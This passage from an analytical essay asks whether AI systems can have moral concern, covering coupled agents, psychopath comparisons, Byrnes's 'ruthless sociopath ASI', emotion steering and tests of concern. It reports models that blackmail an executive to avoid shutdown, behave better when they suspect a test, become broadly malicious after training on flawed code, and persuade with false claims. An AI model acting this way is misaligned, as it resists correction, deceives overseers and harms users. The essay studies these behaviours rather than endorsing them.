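To tell coupling from a direct interest in B's welfare, researchers would have to let the agent block the signal from B. In the invented example with a weight of 0.5, sharing reduces A's felt deficit from 2 to 1.5, but blocking the signal would reduce it to 0. A would do better to block the signal even if doing so added 1 to its own deficit. An agent that evaluated its options by what would happen to B would gain nothing from blocking, because B would still have a deficit of 4. Neither Yoshida and Man nor Sanyal gave their agents a way to block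 the signal, so their experiments can't show which kind of agent they built. The difference matters for attempts to make AI systems considerate by giving them needs and coupling those needs to ours.

Most of Batson's listeners offered to help Carol even when they could easily avoid her, which is a reason to doubt that people work like an agent that acts only to stop the signal. More generally, the homeostatic simulations start from an agent whose only goal is to regulate itself. The two views differ partly over whether people are like that, and building such an agent can't settle the question.

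Some agents help even though nobody built a coupling into them. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) gave language models tasks alongside other models. In one task, an agent needed every place in a shared computing queue to meet its deadline, but a second agent couldn't run anything unless the first gave up some places. Some agents gave them up. In another task, some agents comforted a subordinate agent that had received insulting comments on its code. These models have no energy to maintain, but they learned from large amounts of human writing, in which people often comfort and help one another.

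Cassel and colleagues, who work with the AI company Anthropic, claim to have measured only *apparent* regard for others' welfare, since an agent might share to serve some larger goal. They tested one model more closely, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which showed more regard when helping required less sacrifice and when the other agent expressed more distress. A coupled agent would do the same, and so would C if food were scarce and B were hungrier.

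## Whether moral concern can be attributed to AI systems

Newspapers often compare AI systems to psychopaths, and Nerantzi (2025), a legal scholar, asks in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* how far the comparison holds. She compares AI agents that programmers design to achieve an assigned goal as well as possible with "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous and manipulative but not impulsive, and who often do well in office jobs. She finds that both lack moral emotions, such as guilt and compassion, but can still choose effective means to their ends. Both resemble the perfectly rational, self-interested person of economics textbooks. An agent like this might blackmail its opponent if its goal were to win at chess.

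Nerantzi grants that AI systems differ greatly from psychopaths. Nobody has good evidence that AI systems are conscious or can feel pleasure and pain, and they are autonomous only in that they select actions to reach goals someone else has set. A psychopath has feelings but lacks compassion, whereas an AI system, on her account, lacks compassion because it feels nothing. She narrows this gap by citing a study in which people with psychopathic traits tolerated more pain, and insensitivity to pain went with indifference to the pain of others. But the most psychopathic prisoners in Decety's study responded strongly when they imagined injuries to themselves, so general numbness probably doesn't explain their callousness.

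Comparing AI agents to psychopaths makes them sound more selfish than they have to be. A psychopath wants money and freedom for himself. A program that dispatches ambulances also pursues its goal efficiently and has no emotions, but its goal is to get help to patients. If it sends an ambulance at high speed past a school, it does so because nobody included the children in its goal, not because it puts itself first. As Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would suggest, efficient planning without emotion doesn't determine how an agent treats people.

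Nerantzi focuses mainly on responsibility. Some philosophers think that psychopaths aren't morally responsible, because people need emotions to grasp why harm matters, and it is unfair to blame someone who can only repeat the right words. Others think that the ability to reason is enough. T. M. Scanlon argued that someone who can't see why harming others should count against his action is still taking the position that it doesn't count, and others can blame him for that. Most writers deny that AI systems are responsible. Nerantzi argues that comparing the debates about psychopaths and AI can expose inconsistencies. For example, anyone who blames psychopaths because they can reason has to blame a capable AI agent too, or explain why consciousness matters to blame when compassion doesn't.

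However, someone can have either responsibility or moral concern without the other. A callous man may be fully responsible for what he does, and a toddler who offers his doll to a sad adult is concerned but not responsible. An AI system could therefore have moral concern even if it would make no sense to hold it responsible for its actions.

### What each view requires of an AI system

If understanding others produces concern for them, an AI system that understood people well enough would care about them. Pearce thinks complete understanding would guarantee this. If so, developers could make AI systems kinder just by making them better at working out what things are like for people.

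On the needs view, an AI system could have moral concern only if it needed people and came to care about them in a way that outlasted the need. A system with an instrumental need for people, for example to run power stations and repair its computers, would have a reason to treat them well until machines could do the work. A system with an affiliative need would want people's company or approval as an end in itself. A coupled system's own condition would worsen when people's did.

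Alternatively, an AI system could be like the simulated agent C, which helped B without having any needs, if its training had made people's welfare one of its goals.

### Mind-reading and persuasion in language models

Language models already do well on many tests of understanding. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six of them five tests of emotional intelligence, with questions such as what someone in a described situation would feel, or how best to handle a colleague's anger. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in earlier studies. The models may have met similar questions in their training data, but it is hard to argue that they know little about human feelings.

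Language models don't always use what they infer about a person's knowledge to predict what that person will do. In 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues wrote very short stories about characters who lack some piece of information. In one, Mary picks up a tube of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. Models could usually tell that she didn't know about the mould. But when the researchers asked what such characters would do next, GPT-4o was right only 49.5% of the time. This rose to 93.5% when the prompt included its earlier answer about what the character knew and told it to consider the character's state of mind. Newer models may predict correctly without these additions. Still, the result resembles the finding that psychopathic prisoners can take someone's perspective when asked but are less likely to do so unprompted.

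Persuasion is a more practical test. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters in 64% of the cases where the two weren't equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did about as well as a human. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with 19 models. Adapting the argument to the individual made little difference. Training a model to be persuasive increased its effect by up to 51%, and telling it how to argue increased it by up to 27%, mostly because the models made more factual claims. Many of those claims were false, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

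So a model can persuade people without much insight into them, just as some psychopaths, Song and colleagues suspect, manipulate people with crude flattery. Even where insight helps, it could serve a counsellor or a con man equally well. The experimenters chose what the models should argue for, so the results show how well models pursue an assigned goal, not whether they would mind misleading anyone.

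Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* describes research by Roshni Lulla, a psychology student at the University of Southern California. Lulla asks chatbots to adopt "Dark Triad" personalities, which combine psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others. The chatbots do this with little prompting and often become nastier than she asked. Strongly kind prompts work less well and leave them more or less neutral. Crable gives no figures, and playing a callous character isn't the same as being callous. But a prompt presumably doesn't remove a model's knowledge of what people feel, so if the same model is considerate under one prompt and cruel under another, that knowledge can't explain the difference. Lulla could check whether the knowledge stays the same by giving each personality the same tests of emotional intelligence.

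### Giving machines something to lose

In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues argue that AI developers are building sociopaths by teaching machines to recognise feelings and perform sympathy without giving them feelings. They think that only an AI that is vulnerable and fully empathic will keep people safe. The team includes Kingson Man, who later helped build the simulated agents that shared food, and Antonio Damasio, who studied the accountant EVR. In 2019, Man and Damasio proposed giving machines internal variables that represent their health and that the machines would try to keep in balance. Damasio tells Crable that an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

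This combines vulnerability with coupling, and vulnerability alone does little to produce concern for others. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents could run out of energy but still let their partners starve. Psychopathic people are vulnerable too, since they bleed, get hungry and fear prison. If a vulnerable machine cared about people, it would be because its designers had also made people's welfare affect its own.

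Crable describes a somewhat different link, in which bad actions upset the machine's internal balance and good ones restore it. This works like ordinary reward and punishment, so someone has to decide in advance which actions are good, and the machine has an incentive to tamper with whatever detects the bad ones. Coupling doesn't require a list of good actions, but a coupled machine could still tamper by blocking the signal of how people are doing.

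Vulnerability might also make AI systems more dangerous. A machine that works to protect its own health has a reason to stop people from switching it off and to secure more electricity than it needs. Coupling would counteract this only if the machine gave enough weight to people's welfare, and the simulated agent with a weight of 0.3 kept its food. Designers could build the machine so that shutdown doesn't count as harm, but it would then lack the vulnerability that matters most to living things, and it is unclear how much of the proposal would be left.

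Defenders can point out that AI systems may try to preserve themselves even without a body or a health variable to protect. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, language models managed a fictional company's email and discovered that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Many of the models, which had neither a body nor a health variable, threatened to expose him. This weakens the objection, but adding another source of an unwanted motive would be an odd response to it.

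A further objection is that the machines themselves might suffer. A machine whose health variables are just numbers isn't vulnerable in the way that people are. But if a low number feels bad to the machine, engineers have made something that suffers, coupling makes it suffer from our troubles as well as its own, and a company could run a million copies of it. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, because of the amount of suffering that could result. The simulated agents helped each other although there is no reason to think they felt anything, so useful coupling may not require this risk. Christov-Moore and colleagues would need to explain what real feeling adds to safety, and whether that justifies creating beings that can suffer.

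### Byrnes: sympathy reward and approval reward

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes treats the brain as a learning system with its own rewards and punishments. For example, pain is bad, and food is good when one is hungry. He proposes that an inborn circuit also produces rewards and punishments in response to how other people seem to feel. These depend on whether we regard the person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about us.

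| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friends and people you admire | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemies | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

Sympathy reward is a kind of coupling, and Byrnes explains why earplugs don't switch it off. Someone who is afraid of spiders doesn't relax when she closes her eyes, because merely believing that a spider is nearby is unpleasant. Believing that a friend is suffering is also unpleasant, even if he is in another country. But she could still escape the feeling by thinking about something else, deciding that he doesn't matter, or convincing herself that he is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He thinks approval reward is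 part of the answer, because people enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate people whom others would admire. One reader compared this with Smith's impartial spectator.

If Byrnes is right, people could still care about others for their own sake. On his account, when a thought leads to a reward, the person comes to want what she was thinking of as an end in itself. For example, she wants her friend to be happy, rather than wanting the reward signal in her own brain. However, Byrnes also thinks people unlearn desires that stop predicting rewards, so her concern would be real but would fade if the circuit stopped supporting it.

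Byrnes suggests that sympathy reward and approval reward are both very weak in a central type of sociopath, who has unusually low physiological arousal. He thinks arousal amplifies social rewards but not hunger, so such a person would want food as much as anyone but hardly care about disappointing his mother. Byrnes acknowledges that this is speculative, and nobody has yet found the circuit.

A reader who replied to Byrnes doesn't fit the pattern neatly. She wrote that she had almost no empathic concern or guilt but was extremely sensitive to what people thought of her. On the rare occasions when a loved one's distress upset her, she felt no urge to relieve it and often got angry. If her description is accurate, neither wanting approval nor sharing distress is enough to produce concern. Byrnes thought she was a different type from the sociopaths he had in mind, and might feel guilt without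 recognising it. He also suggested that very strong distress may lead people to shut others out, as someone might pick up one piece of litter in a park but walk away from a heap of it.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes applies his view to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He thinks an AI that could run a company for years or found a new science would have only two ways, in practice, to find actions that work. It could imitate people or search for whatever actions bring about the results it wants. Searching tends to make an AI pursue harmless goals ruthlessly. An AI that wants people to be happy may drug them, and one that loses points for lying may learn not to get caught.

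Byrnes thinks that language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation. Because most people aren't ruthless, he doesn't expect models that imitate them to be ruthless by default. But he argues that imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so developers will eventually rely on search. Unless they have learned by then how to build in something like human social instincts, he argues, the resulting AI will be a ruthless sociopath.

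A commenter replied that developers already use more and more reinforcement learning, which rewards results, to train language models. The commenter suggested that a model that begins by imitating people might keep human-like goals as it gets better at achieving them, since people invented writing and science by looking for what worked and had social instincts the whole time. Byrnes answered by imagining millions of language models sealed in a virtual world for thousands of years. To make scientific progress, they would need a way to choose which new ideas to keep, and it would have to favour ideas that work. He argues that over the centuries this selection would dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

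This reply gives a reason to expect the models to change, but not specifically to lose concern. If models in the box depended on one another, selection might even favour concern, as Tomasello and colleagues think it did among our ancestors. But that concern would be for other models, and people outside the box could be like Hume's creatures, who cannot retaliate.

Other readers doubted that developers should give an AI approval reward, since the AI might deceive people into approving of it or alter itself to always feel approved of. Byrnes shares these worries. Wanting approval is also a poor substitute for sympathy. If a man shows a chatbot his hopeless business plan, a chatbot that wants his approval will praise the plan, while one that wants him to fare well will tell him not to mortgage his house for it.

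### Concern learned from human writing

Perhaps an AI system can have concern without any of these drives. Human writing is full of people who comfort, warn and rescue one another, and a model can't predict such writing well without learning how caring people behave. Developers then train the model further on feedback, which usually favours considerate answers. This training could produce a lasting disposition to give weight to other people's welfare, with no hunger or loneliness behind it. In Cassel and colleagues' study, language models gave up places in a computing queue although nobody had built any coupling into them.

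A model trained with rewards isn't necessarily after only the reward. Natural selection favoured helping among our ancestors, but this doesn't mean that every helpful person is calculating what they will gain. The important question is whether the model learned to help people or to give answers that raters like. These aims lead to the same behaviour in most conversations. The behaviour differs when raters can't tell good advice from bad, so researchers should study those cases.

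It is also uncertain how stable the disposition is. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards it gave malicious answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity. The original model gave no such answers to those questions. If training on flawed code can do this, a model's kindness isn't very secure. But the change spread far beyond code, which suggests that the model had something like a general character for the training to alter, rather than a collection of separate polite habits.

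Lulla's chatbots raise the question of whether the disposition belongs to the model or to a character it plays. An actor who plays a torturer can still care about others offstage, but it isn't clear that a language model has any dispositions apart from those of its characters. If the considerate assistant is only the character it plays most often, any concern may belong to that character and end when a user asks for a different one.

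Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, draws on Aristotle to argue that a system would also need continuity over time to have a lasting character, so that its experiences can build up into a history. It would need a model of itself that ties this history to stable values, and something like a body to regulate, so that things can go well or badly for it. If this is right, the needs view is partly right about AI. Continuity and a self-model are plausible requirements because they help to explain how a disposition could last. The bodily requirement is less convincing as a condition for concern. Agent C could go on feeding B for years, through many changes in its circumstances, without having anything at stake itself.

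### Emotion-like representations inside models

Researchers can also look inside language models for states that function like emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) discusses a study in which Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found internal representations of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers could strengthen or weaken a representation while the model was working, a technique called steering. In a simulated company, the model used blackmail in 22% of runs. The rate rose to 72% when they strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to 0% when they did the opposite.

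These representations therefore affect what the model does as well as how it sounds. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, also steered emotions inside models and changed how well they reasoned, how safely they behaved and how they acted over several steps. Strengthening an emotion didn't always strengthen its effect. By contrast, *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traces the circuits that control emotional expression in what a model writes. Those circuits help explain how a model displays an emotion, which it could do without concern for anyone.

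Anthropic's researchers call the states they found "functional emotions" and don't claim that the model feels them. Goldenberg and Gross think even this label is too strong. In people, an emotion begins with interpreting a situation and then reorganises how the mind works. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to run until the danger has passed. They find some evidence that Claude interprets situations this way, but none that its processing then reorganises itself. They don't think an emotion requires a body or conscious feeling, since they think a group can have a collective emotion, as when a shared threat draws everyone's attention.

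Their objection would be stronger if they had tested it. The sequence of computations in a language model is fixed, but how much weight the model gives each earlier word depends on the text, and may well depend on a steered emotion too. Researchers could steer the model toward "afraid" and see whether it gives more weight to the threatening parts of a story and less to the rest.

Even a full set of emotions wouldn't amount to moral concern, because people can be desperate, proud or frightened entirely on their own account. Representations of other people's emotions are more relevant. Zare reports that Claude represents the emotions of the present speaker separately from those of the other speaker. Affective empathy requires this separation, but so does ordinary mind-reading, which people can do without concern, as when someone selling fake cures keeps track of who is frightened.

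Better evidence would be a representation that becomes active when someone else is in need and causes the model to help. If researchers suppressed it and the model stopped helping but could still accurately describe what the person felt, they would have separated understanding from concern within a single system, which no comparison of clinical groups has done cleanly.

### Does concern have to be felt?

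On a functional view, concern is any state that responds to how others are faring, counts in favour of helping them in many kinds of situation, competes with other goals, and continues when there is nothing to gain. A thermostat that keeps a nursery warm doesn't have concern for the baby, because it responds only to the temperature of the room and would keep heating it if the baby had a fever. A language model might meet these conditions to some degree.

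Others think that concern requires feeling, and that a machine that helps people without feeling anything only acts as if it cared. Nerantzi similarly says that understanding what it means to harm someone requires having experienced pain.

Ordinary cases give the functional view some support. A surgeon is still concerned about her patient while she concentrates on an artery and feels nothing about him. A defender of the feeling view can reply that she would be upset if he died, and that her concern consists partly in her tendency to have such feelings. The functionalist can then ask what the feelings add if a machine would go to as much trouble for the patient and give up as much. One answer is that, in the surgeon's case, there is *someone* to whom the patient matters.

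Moral concern, defined as being moved by another's welfare for that other's sake, can be understood in terms of either function or feeling, because "moved" has both senses. The relevant sense depends on why one asks. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system will look after her when nobody is checking needs only the functional answer. A man who wants to know whether his AI companion loves him is asking about feeling, which he cannot determine by testing the companion's behaviour.

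### Tests that could tell concern from display

Researchers could test AI agents much as they would test the waiter, by removing the tip and the onlookers. Suppose an agent with a fixed budget of computing time for its own work finds a misdirected email from a pensioner who is about to send his savings to a fraudster. Its instructions allow it to answer such emails but don't ask it to, and warning him will use up part of the budget. Nobody appears to be keeping a record, the agent's training never rewarded this kind of help, and the man isn't a customer and can do nothing for the agent.

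Each of these features excludes a different explanation of why the agent might help, but only if the agent doesn't suspect a test.

| Feature | What it is meant to exclude | What changes if the agent suspects a test |
|---|---|---|
| Helping is costly | politeness that costs nothing | the budget may be fictional, so the agent loses nothing |
| Nobody is watching | concern for reputation | the researchers are watching |
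| Helping earns no reward | working for approval | a good result may affect its training or release |
| The man is useless to the agent | treating him as a means | he is useful as a way to pass the test |

AI models often suspect that they are being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. What models say about being tested also correlates with how they behave. In Anthropic's blackmail experiments, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

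A suspicious agent could also fail a test it would have passed in real life. If it thinks the pensioner doesn't exist, it has no reason to spend anything on saving him, however much it cares about real people. Suspicion can therefore hide an agent's concern as well as make it appear concerned when it isn't, so researchers need to find out whether the agent believes the man is real before they interpret what it does.

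Judging concern by what an agent gives up also has a problem. Giving something up is a sacrifice only for someone who wanted to keep it, and it is unclear whether a language model wants anything for itself. If its budget belongs to a customer, an agent that spends it on the pensioner is giving away the customer's money. An agent like C, which has no needs, could not make a sacrifice. Researchers could still measure how much weight an agent gives to the pensioner's welfare by testing how much of its other goals it will give up for him, as Lockwood's study tested how hard volunteers would squeeze for a stranger.

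Removing every reward for helping is also difficult. Even if the agent gains nothing today, its developers rewarded thousands of helpful answers during training, so it may be helping out of habit. Habit and concern should lead to different behavior in unfamiliar situations. An agent with a habit of sending warnings will send one to the pensioner, while one concerned about him should notice that he can't read English, or that the fraudster has access to his email, and look for another way to reach him.

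Researchers can try to make a test harder for the agent to detect by using records of real work, but then they can't control the details. They can also suppress the agent's internal representation of being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's behaviour got worse in some cases, which suggests that some of its earlier good behaviour had depended on that representation. But suppressing a representation may disturb other parts of the model too.

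Another approach is to make real help look bad. For instance, the only way to save the pensioner's money might leave the agent with a low score and what looks like a careless mistake on its record, while a kind but useless letter would look excellent. An agent that was only trying to impress its examiners would write the letter. However, future models will probably be trained on descriptions of such experiments, and may learn that examiners admire secret sacrifices.

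Failure would be easier to interpret if an agent believed the pensioner was real, knew it could easily save him, and ignored him even though it thought people were watching. The researchers would then have good evidence that it didn't care about him.
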